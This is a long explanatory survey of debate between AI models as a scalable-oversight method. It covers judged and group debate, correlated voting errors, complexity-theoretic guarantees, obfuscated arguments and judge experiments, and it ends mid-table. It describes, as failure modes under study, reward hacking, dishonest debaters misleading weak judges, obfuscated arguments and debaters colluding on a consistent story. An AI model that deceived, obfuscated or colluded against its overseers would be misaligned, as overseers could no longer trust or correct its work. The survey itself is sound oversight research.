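# Debate between AI models as a method of oversight, and whether one dissenting model restores accuracy

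## Two kinds of debate and three jobs for a dissenter

Debate is a method in which two or more AI models argue over the answer to a question before anyone relies on that answer. The models are nearly always large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. In judged debate, two models argue about an answer and a separate, weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides. This kind of debate grew out of a concern with supervision. In group debate, several models answer the same question, see one another's answers, revise their own, and settle the matter by vote or consensus. It grew out of attempts to get more accurate answers from existing models. Researchers hope that disagreement will expose mistakes in both kinds.

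### The oversight problem

Suppose a company asks an AI model for a program and gets back twenty thousand lines of code within the hour. A programmer has to approve the code before it goes into use. It runs, it passes the tests, and the comments read well. But to make sure it never mishandles some rare input, the programmer would have to work through all of it, which could take weeks, and parts may rely on techniques the programmer has never learned. The programmer will probably approve the code because it looks right.

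Software companies already have a mild form of this problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at one multinational software company, describes human review as a bottleneck because AI can write code faster than people can review it. Using AI to review code was not correlated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of proposed changes. These findings concern workload at a single company and do not show how many errors reviewers miss.

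Such errors matter more when the reviewer's verdict also trains the model. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a person or another model scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. A scorer who cannot tell correct work from work that is merely convincing will reward both. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score while the quality the score was meant to measure falls. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that approving a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, because approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward.

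In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how well a person can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. In a third group, even a fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves are usually called scalable oversight. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give examples of where such methods would be useful: summaries of long documents, records of what a coding agent did, open-ended research, and questions that depend on value judgements.

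### Judged debate

The 2018 proposal turned supervision into a zero-sum game between two models. Each model answers the same question, and the two then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Training pushes each model to maximise its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge can decide without seeing a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali, because the debaters have narrowed the question to a point the judge can settle. Each debater has to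 challenge the other's weak arguments, and Alice would lose if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through.

Later versions often give the models unequal parts. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one model, the solver, writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a critic, a model whose role is to assess or attack another model's answer, writes an objection. Each reasons before writing, and neither the other player nor the judge sees that reasoning. The judge, a weaker model that does not change during training, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and neither reward uses an answer key.

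With the twenty thousand lines of code, the critic's best move would be to name one input on which the program gives a wrong result. The programmer can try that input without reading all the code. Elasky and colleagues saw critics help judges this way on competitive programming problems, though their critics could agree with a solution as well as dispute it. Studies usually measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed.

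### Group debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described a form of group debate that many later studies follow. In one school arithmetic example, two copies of the same model separately calculated how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy got the relations between the stones wrong, tried out some numbers and answered 225. The other worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gave the correct answer, 595. Each copy then received both solutions and a request for an updated response. The copy that had answered 225 accepted the 140 rubies but miscalculated the emeralds and answered 560. After one more exchange, both copies answered 595.

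Here every model sees the question and everyone's previous answer. There is no outside judge or reward, only a prompt asking each model to take the others' opinions into account. The right answer prevailed in this case, but nothing in the procedure favours it. If the other copy had given way, the pair would have agreed on 225. Du and colleagues noticed that their models were rather "agreeable", perhaps because developers had trained them to follow instructions and please people. Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

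*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) defines the procedure formally. Each of N models first answers independently. In each later round, every model sees the previous round's answers from some or all of the models and answers again. After T of these rounds, a vote picks the most frequent answer. Plain majority voting is the case where T is zero, so it is the natural baseline for group debate. Choi and colleagues found that voting alone accounted for most of the gain over a single model.

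A good or bad result for one arrangement is weak evidence about the other. A model that changes its mind loses the vacation debate, but changing minds is how the group in the gem problem reaches an answer. We can therefore learn little about a debater rewarded for not giving way from an experiment in which models give way to their peers. A judged debate succeeds if it helps a judge recognise an answer the judge could not have found alone, whereas the members of a group are often copies of one model, with no weaker party to inform. Oversight has also worked if a critic gets the judge to reject a faulty program, even if nobody yet has a working one, but a group that rejects every candidate has failed to answer.

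Some researchers, including Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, explicitly distinguish their work on weak judges from the use of debate to improve a model's own answers. Labels in the wider literature are less reliable. Papers usually call group debate "multi-agent debate", but Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies under that heading in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no widely accepted definition. The final decision was collective in 52.3% of the designs they counted and made by a judge model in 39.1%. Those judges mostly weigh or combine the other models' outputs, so having a judge does not by itself make a study about oversight. By the survey's count, each design also involves about a dozen separate choices, and when authors don't state them, comparisons are unreliable even within group debate.

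### Majority voting and correlated errors

The case for letting models vote goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as voters join. If three voters are each right 70% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

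The gain from majority voting depends on the voters making their errors independently. If the three voters instead always give the same answer on half of all questions and err independently on the other half, each is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 74.2% of the time, and half the gain is lost. If they give the same answer on every question, the majority is no more accurate than a single voter.

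*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of repeated attempts at competition mathematics, calculates that N correlated votes are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as about 2.6 votes. Adding attempts soon stops helping, because the total never rises above 1/ρ, or about 3.3 votes in this case. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the share of voters who are right. If the correlation stays positive as the group grows, that variance levels off at p(1 − p)ρ, where p is each voter's accuracy, instead of shrinking towards zero as it would with independent errors.

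Language models make the same mistakes. This matters when they vote on a multiple-choice question, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes only if the wrong votes are split among several options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Using better models therefore doesn't solve the problem, and buying them from several vendors only partly solves it.

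Newer models show the pattern too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is a little strong. The vote still beat the average model, and that is the fairer comparison for someone who does not know in advance which model is best. The 98.4% also somewhat overstates what the group knew, because with 15 models and four options, some right answers will be lucky guesses. Still, on many of the questions that the vote got wrong, a dissenter had the right answer.

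### Three jobs for a dissenter

A dissenter is a model whose stated answer differs from the majority's, whether or not that answer is correct. What it can achieve depends on whom it has to persuade.

When a judge decides the debate, the dissenter has to persuade only the judge, not its opponent. There may be no majority, just one model with an answer and another that disputes it, and the judge doesn't decide by counting votes. The dissenter has to supply something the judge can check, such as an input that breaks a program, and the judge has to be able and willing to check it. Correlated errors can undermine this kind of debate too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

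An ally is a dissenter with a different task. It gives the correct answer in front of a model that faces a panel of others agreeing on a wrong one. The ally need not win the argument or the vote. It succeeds if the model sticks to the answer it would have given alone. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports experiments of this kind and measures conformity as the share of trials in which a model drops its own answer for the majority's wrong one. The idea comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments with people, in which a single ally greatly reduced conformity. In such experiments the ally is right by design, because the researchers know the correct answer and have the ally give it.

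A lone dissenter's task is hardest in a group that votes, because it must persuade enough others to form a majority, which means one other member in a group of three and three in a group of seven. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied this situation with logic puzzles, where a correct minority had to persuade the others before a majority vote. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the lone model is right. Three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions, and 39.1% of the debates ended in a split of two against one. The lone model was right in 25.5% of those splits. Majority voting scored 74.3% overall, and a method that always recognised when the lone model was right would have scored 84.3%. Always siding with the dissenter would not achieve that ten-point gain, because the dissenter was wrong in about three quarters of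 the splits.

Developers can also create dissent on purpose by instructing a model to disagree regardless of what it believes. This assigned dissenter, or devil's advocate, can fill any of these roles. But unlike spontaneous dissent, its disagreement alone is no evidence that the majority is wrong.

Whether one dissenter restores accuracy is therefore a separate question for each job, with its own baseline. For a judge, the baseline is the verdicts the same judge reaches when nobody opposes the answer. For a model under pressure, it is the model's accuracy when it answers alone. For a group, it is a simple vote taken before any discussion. A dissenter may help in one job and not in another. For example, a counterexample that settles the question for a judge who tests it may have no effect on a group whose members have already begun to converge.

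## The 2018 proposal and the theory behind it

The vacation debate between Alice and Bob shows how an opponent can help a judge who knows less than either debater. Irving and colleagues set exact rules for such debates and derived from them a mathematical result about how hard a question a weak judge can settle. Most later theory deals with one assumption in that result, that the opponent can find the flaw in a false argument.

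### The rules of the game

As in the vacation debate, the two models state their answers and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge follows an instruction, such as to choose the model that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one model's win is the other's loss. After training, the models can give a user an answer without debating it. To save human time, Irving and colleagues expected another model, trained to predict people's verdicts, to judge most of the training debates.

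Each model chooses what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. The judge must award the win to a debater who refutes even one of the opponent's points, however many others still stand. This lets a debate follow a single line of argument to its end. The rule works less well when a case combines many pieces of weak evidence, because refuting one piece proves little. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack only the overstated ones.

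The proposal assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, a model that lies should usually lose. The researchers hoped that both models would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could in every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. They also hoped that ordinary training would find such an equilibrium.

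### What a weak judge can decide

A novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a professional's move was good. But if a second professional plays the rest of the game against the first, the novice can count the score at the end.

Arguments can work in the same way. Suppose Alice's answer rests on ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and each of those rests on ten more, down through six levels. The full argument ends in a million elementary claims. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her first ten sub-claims is false, and Bob names it. Alice has to defend it with the ten claims it rests on, at least one of which is false, and Bob names that one. After six steps, the judge has to check only one of the million elementary claims. If Alice's answer is right and she argues honestly, Bob has no false claim to name.

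This only works if Bob chooses well. If just one of the million claims is false and he picks branches at random, he reaches it once in a million debates, so an opponent that disagrees without knowing where the error is would be almost useless. Even if he picks the right branch nine times out of ten, he gets all six choices right only 53% of the time.

Irving and colleagues formalized debate using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can decide the problems in the class P. If a model proposes a solution x to a question q and H checks it, H can decide the larger class NP, where the answer is yes if H(q, x) accepts for some x. If an opponent then replies with y, the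 condition becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", so the first model wins only if it has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that debate can decide with optimal play are those in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By the theorem, each of these problems has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

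Counting primes is one of the paper's examples. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 primes below one million, and that 41,538 of them are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong too. Bob says which half, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up at each split and test whether the final number is prime.

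The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. One reason the paper gives for why debate might fail is that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of such a debate the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes out every intermediate result of a calculation built from simple logical operations on two bits. Bob either accepts them all or points to one operation whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then that operation's output and two inputs. For a calculation with s operations, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million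 operations.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide a debate correctly. This number grows only logarithmically with the length of the question for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint allowed for each question length. They estimate that a question of a million bits would require around 20 bits. That is a little optimistic, because the limit they prove depends on the size of the calculation that checks the debate, and a check with a trillion operations would raise it to 43, which is still tiny. The result assumes all-powerful debaters, and the paper leaves open what happens with limited debaters, with a judge whose workings the debaters cannot inspect, and with actual language models.

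### The digit experiment

The 2018 paper also describes a small experiment in which the debaters see more than the judge, as a substitute for thinking better than the judge. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

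Two players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each declared a digit, and then they took turns revealing one pixel of the stroke at a time. The judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. The liar played nine games per image, one for each wrong digit, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the lies succeeded. The honest player still won on 88.9% of images when six pixels were revealed and 85.2% when four were. When the liar did not have to commit to one digit at the start, those figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

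The experiment shows that opposing players can steer a weak judge towards the truth, at least in a game where neither can fake the evidence. The players were search procedures rather than trained models. They tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely, which is about as close to optimal play as one could hope for. The judge's accuracy was compared with its accuracy on random pixels, so the result doesn't show how much better it did than it would have with a single player choosing all the pixels unopposed, as in consultancy.

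The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, was easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest player who recognized the lie could have ruled out an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules did not allow it.

### Obfuscated arguments

The next tests used people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics puzzles. *Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes tricks that dishonest debaters found and the rule changes that stopped them. One trick was to use an ambiguous phrase and decide later what it had meant. Cross-examination stopped this by letting the opponent ask a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, what it meant. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since then, so it cannot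 tailor its reply. For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends the theory beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs can be exponentially long.

Researchers found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but only a few of the many steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

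Their simplest example is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater knows the answer is yes. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of those statements is false, but if the honest debater could reliably say which, it could factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The dishonest debater can meanwhile claim that the honest debater's proof also contains a mistake that is hard to locate.

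Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The physics debates worried them more. They described a general method in which the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, argues that the sub-claim supports its answer, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

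Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. One that the researchers mapped out as a tree already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and a judge often needed to be 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. Spot checks may not distinguish an honest argument, where every step is correct, from an obfuscated one, where nearly every step is. The evidence comes from a few puzzles and human debaters, so it shows that the obfuscation strategy exists but not how often trained models would find it.

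In the million-claim tree, obfuscation leaves Bob guessing at random which branch to choose. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater can prove in full. In complexity theory, this means that debate can settle only problems in MA, rather than those in NEXP. MA is the class of problems with polynomial-length proofs that a judge can check in polynomial time using random numbers. This is a serious loss because experts are often rightly confident of things they know from experience but could not prove step by step to a layperson.

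### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out her entire argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob reads it all and names one step for the judge to check. In the million-claim tree, Bob now has to examine all million elementary claims, but the judge still checks only one. Alice would have to write out the work showing that RSA-2048 has no factor below X, rather than simply assert it.

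The guarantee is that the honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

The paper also covers judgements on which people disagree. In its example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

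The proof for this version requires that if no judgement's probability shifts by more than some amount δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × δ, where K is a fixed number. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K². That number can be constant and still be large. Even with K equal to 1, the formula in the published protocol gives roughly 20 million samples of one judgement. The version without this variation needs only a handful.

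Two of the assumptions are hard to meet. First, the debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and the paper leaves open what happens when those judgements are systematically wrong. Second, the complete argument must be short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may do a short calculation whose human-readable version is far too long to produce. Debate was meant to help in such cases by showing the judge one path through an argument that nobody writes out in full.

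### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to following one path but changed Bob's task. He now only has to give sensible probabilities for the sub-claims, rather than find the false one.

Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true. Alice says whether his number is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims. Bob gives probabilities for those. If they imply a different number for the original claim than the one he gave, Alice earns a reward if she called the direction of his error correctly and loses the same amount if she called it wrongly. She then chooses one sub-claim and the process repeats, with larger stakes each round. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

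Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing because she cannot point to a large error in Bob's estimates, even though he never found the flaw.

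Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument by casting a little doubt on every sub-claim, so the protocol protects Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten sub-claims that must all be true has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

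The paper proves that if an argument is stable and Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly, honesty earns her a positive expected reward whatever Bob does. It also proves that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low without using vastly more computation than she does. If her argument is unstable, she loses on average even when she is right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) as the protocol returning no answer, which is safer than returning a false one. The protocol is therefore a poor fit for mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving those to a computer proof checker.

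The guarantee has other limits:

- It holds on average over many questions, not for each one.
- Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The result describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response.
- The proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs to know the true answers. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would produce him.
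- The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. That is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten.

An earlier preprint of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

### The cost of a fragile argument

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) present a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to individual sub-claims, and if a calculation confirms this, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues from there until it reaches a single elementary claim, which a human judge checks.

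Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, and that a majority would settle it. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support it. If she had said 50 of 99, a single wrongly counted paper would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new protocol, he can reject that argument as too fragile.

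The measure behind this is fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues show is equivalent to the ρ of prover-estimator debate. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. Any set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if their answers were reversed must have a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. Over d levels, his chance of catching the lie is at least 1/ρ^d.

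With 99 sub-claims at each of six levels, the full tree has about 940 billion elementary claims. If ρ is 4 throughout, one debate has at least a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching a lie, and repeating the debate about 12,300 times raises the chance to 95%. That is a lot of debates, but far fewer than the number of claims in the tree. In the earlier tree, where all ten sub-claims must be true at every step, ρ is 10 and ρ^d is a million. The protocol then does no better than picking elementary claims at random.

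The guarantee improves on prover-estimator debate because it holds for each individual question and because honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice must still be able to find a sturdy argument and answer all its sub-claims correctly. The theorem does not establish how many important questions have such arguments.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Such a protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries, even if it can see Alice's whole tree and has an honest Bob to help. This total includes Bob's own queries, so it does not contradict the 2023 result, where the judge checks little but Bob has to go through everything. To get past this limit, researchers would have to assume more about how human judgement works. Li and colleagues leave open whether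 Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could help.

### When an opponent is needed

A judge may be able to assess some arguments without an opposing debater. In complexity theory, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but only if there is a full mathematical description of the calculation. Nobody has such a description of human judgement. The debate theorem does not require one, which is the main theoretical reason for adding a second model.

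Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that one prover is enough if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of the human judgements wrong, because the judge can then spot-check. If the conclusion can withstand errors in 1% of the judgements, their most efficient protocol needs about a hundred checks, though it is secure only against a prover with limited computing power. If the conclusion depends on every judgement, spot checks fail, and earlier work they cite proves that no single-prover method can work efficiently for all such cases.

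An opponent is therefore most valuable when an argument is fragile, because someone has to find the one wrong step. Obfuscation also does the most damage in these arguments. Doubly-efficient debate can handle them if they are short enough to write out, but none of these protocols helps a debater who cannot find the flaw in a longer one.

Chen and colleagues write that debate assumes two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful, and they doubt that this is realistic. Equal ability is the easiest condition to meet, since the same model can play both sides. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if both believe a false step, neither will challenge it.

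Incentives can go wrong during training even when the rules are sound. Irving and colleagues worried that two models might learn to be honest and then, with no lies to practise on, lose the ability to detect them. One model could then go back to lying and win for a while. They also did not think rewarding both models for honesty would help. The judge has no independent way to recognise honesty, so the models could agree on a consistent story and both collect the reward. The opponent has to gain something by exposing a real error, and a model that is merely told to object has no such incentive.

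## What an opponent does for a weaker judge

Most experiments on judged debate leave out the training that the 2018 proposal depends on. Researchers ask people or existing models to argue for an answer and count how often the judge picks the right answer. These experiments cannot show how models would argue after training to win, but they can show whether a judge decides better after hearing two sides than after hearing one side or none.

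### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The earliest experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Judges had 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it. Selected quotations from the story made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the group added a round of counter-arguments, in case the two sides needed to answer each other, and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% with quotations alone, a difference small enough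 to be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story at all. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, could read it and quote short passages, which the software highlighted as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which they questioned a single person. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four for consultancies.

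The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. An opponent protects the judge against skilled deception, and GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. In its consultancies, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

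In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between models made weaker judges more accurate. They generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. For human judges the figures were 88%, 78% and 60%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the selection strengthened arguments for the right answer more than arguments for the wrong one. In consultancies, greater persuasiveness lowered the judges' accuracy.

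Hiding the text matters because the judge then has almost no other information. Any genuine quotation is new to the judge, and the opponent can supply the passages that the other side would rather leave out. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer, evidence that an opponent would have quoted. In the two Parrish experiments, the judges already had quotations for both answers, with or without the arguments, so the arguments could add less.

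An opponent who reveals hidden passages doesn't help a programmer reviewing twenty thousand lines of code, who can see every line but lacks the time and skill to review them all. Even where the text is hidden, debate gives the judge only part of the missing information. The model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment scored 92.5% when they could read the story themselves, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between no help and full access. That result also depended on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues expect that without one, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was true, and the judge could not find out.

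### Consultancy as a comparison

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions. In six of them, including sets on mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped reliably only when a text was hidden from the judge. On the text-only questions where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 judged better with debate, while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than without it, as did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged copies of itself.

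If debate beats consultancy everywhere but often fails to beat giving the judge no help, then part of its lead over consultancy comes from consultancy making judges worse. This happens because researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant scores exactly 50%, however much the consultant knows. Michael and colleagues chose this design to represent a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. The design is reasonable for that purpose, but it poorly represents the ordinary situation in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this situation also has the structure of a consultancy, but ordinary models do not pick the wrong side half the time.

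A fairer version, open consultancy, lets the consultant argue for the answer it believes. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments that answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions and 84% of the visible text-only ones, so a judge could do well by agreeing. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate with an open consultant than in an open debate, where an opponent automatically took the other side. Judges noticed much more often that the first model was wrong if it had an opponent, but the opponent also talked some judges out of the right answer when the first model was right. The value of an opponent therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and on how much worse it is to approve a bad answer than to reject a good one.

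Debate's lead also shrinks when the judge hears two consultants instead of one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that on hard questions judges were right 65.7% of the time after a debate, 56.7% after hearing a single consultant, and 62.0% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other. Hearing both cases therefore accounted for more than half of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant, and the debaters' replies to each other accounted for the rest.

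### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues designed an experiment that hid no evidence from the judge and did not require any model to argue for something false. A proposer wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it. A critic, played by the same model, read the solution and said whether it agreed. After two rounds of speeches, the judge, a weaker model that could see the problem and the solution, decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another.

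The study scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with what share of the solutions that deserve the verdict get it. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43%.

The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution itself, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

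| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, then 98% |
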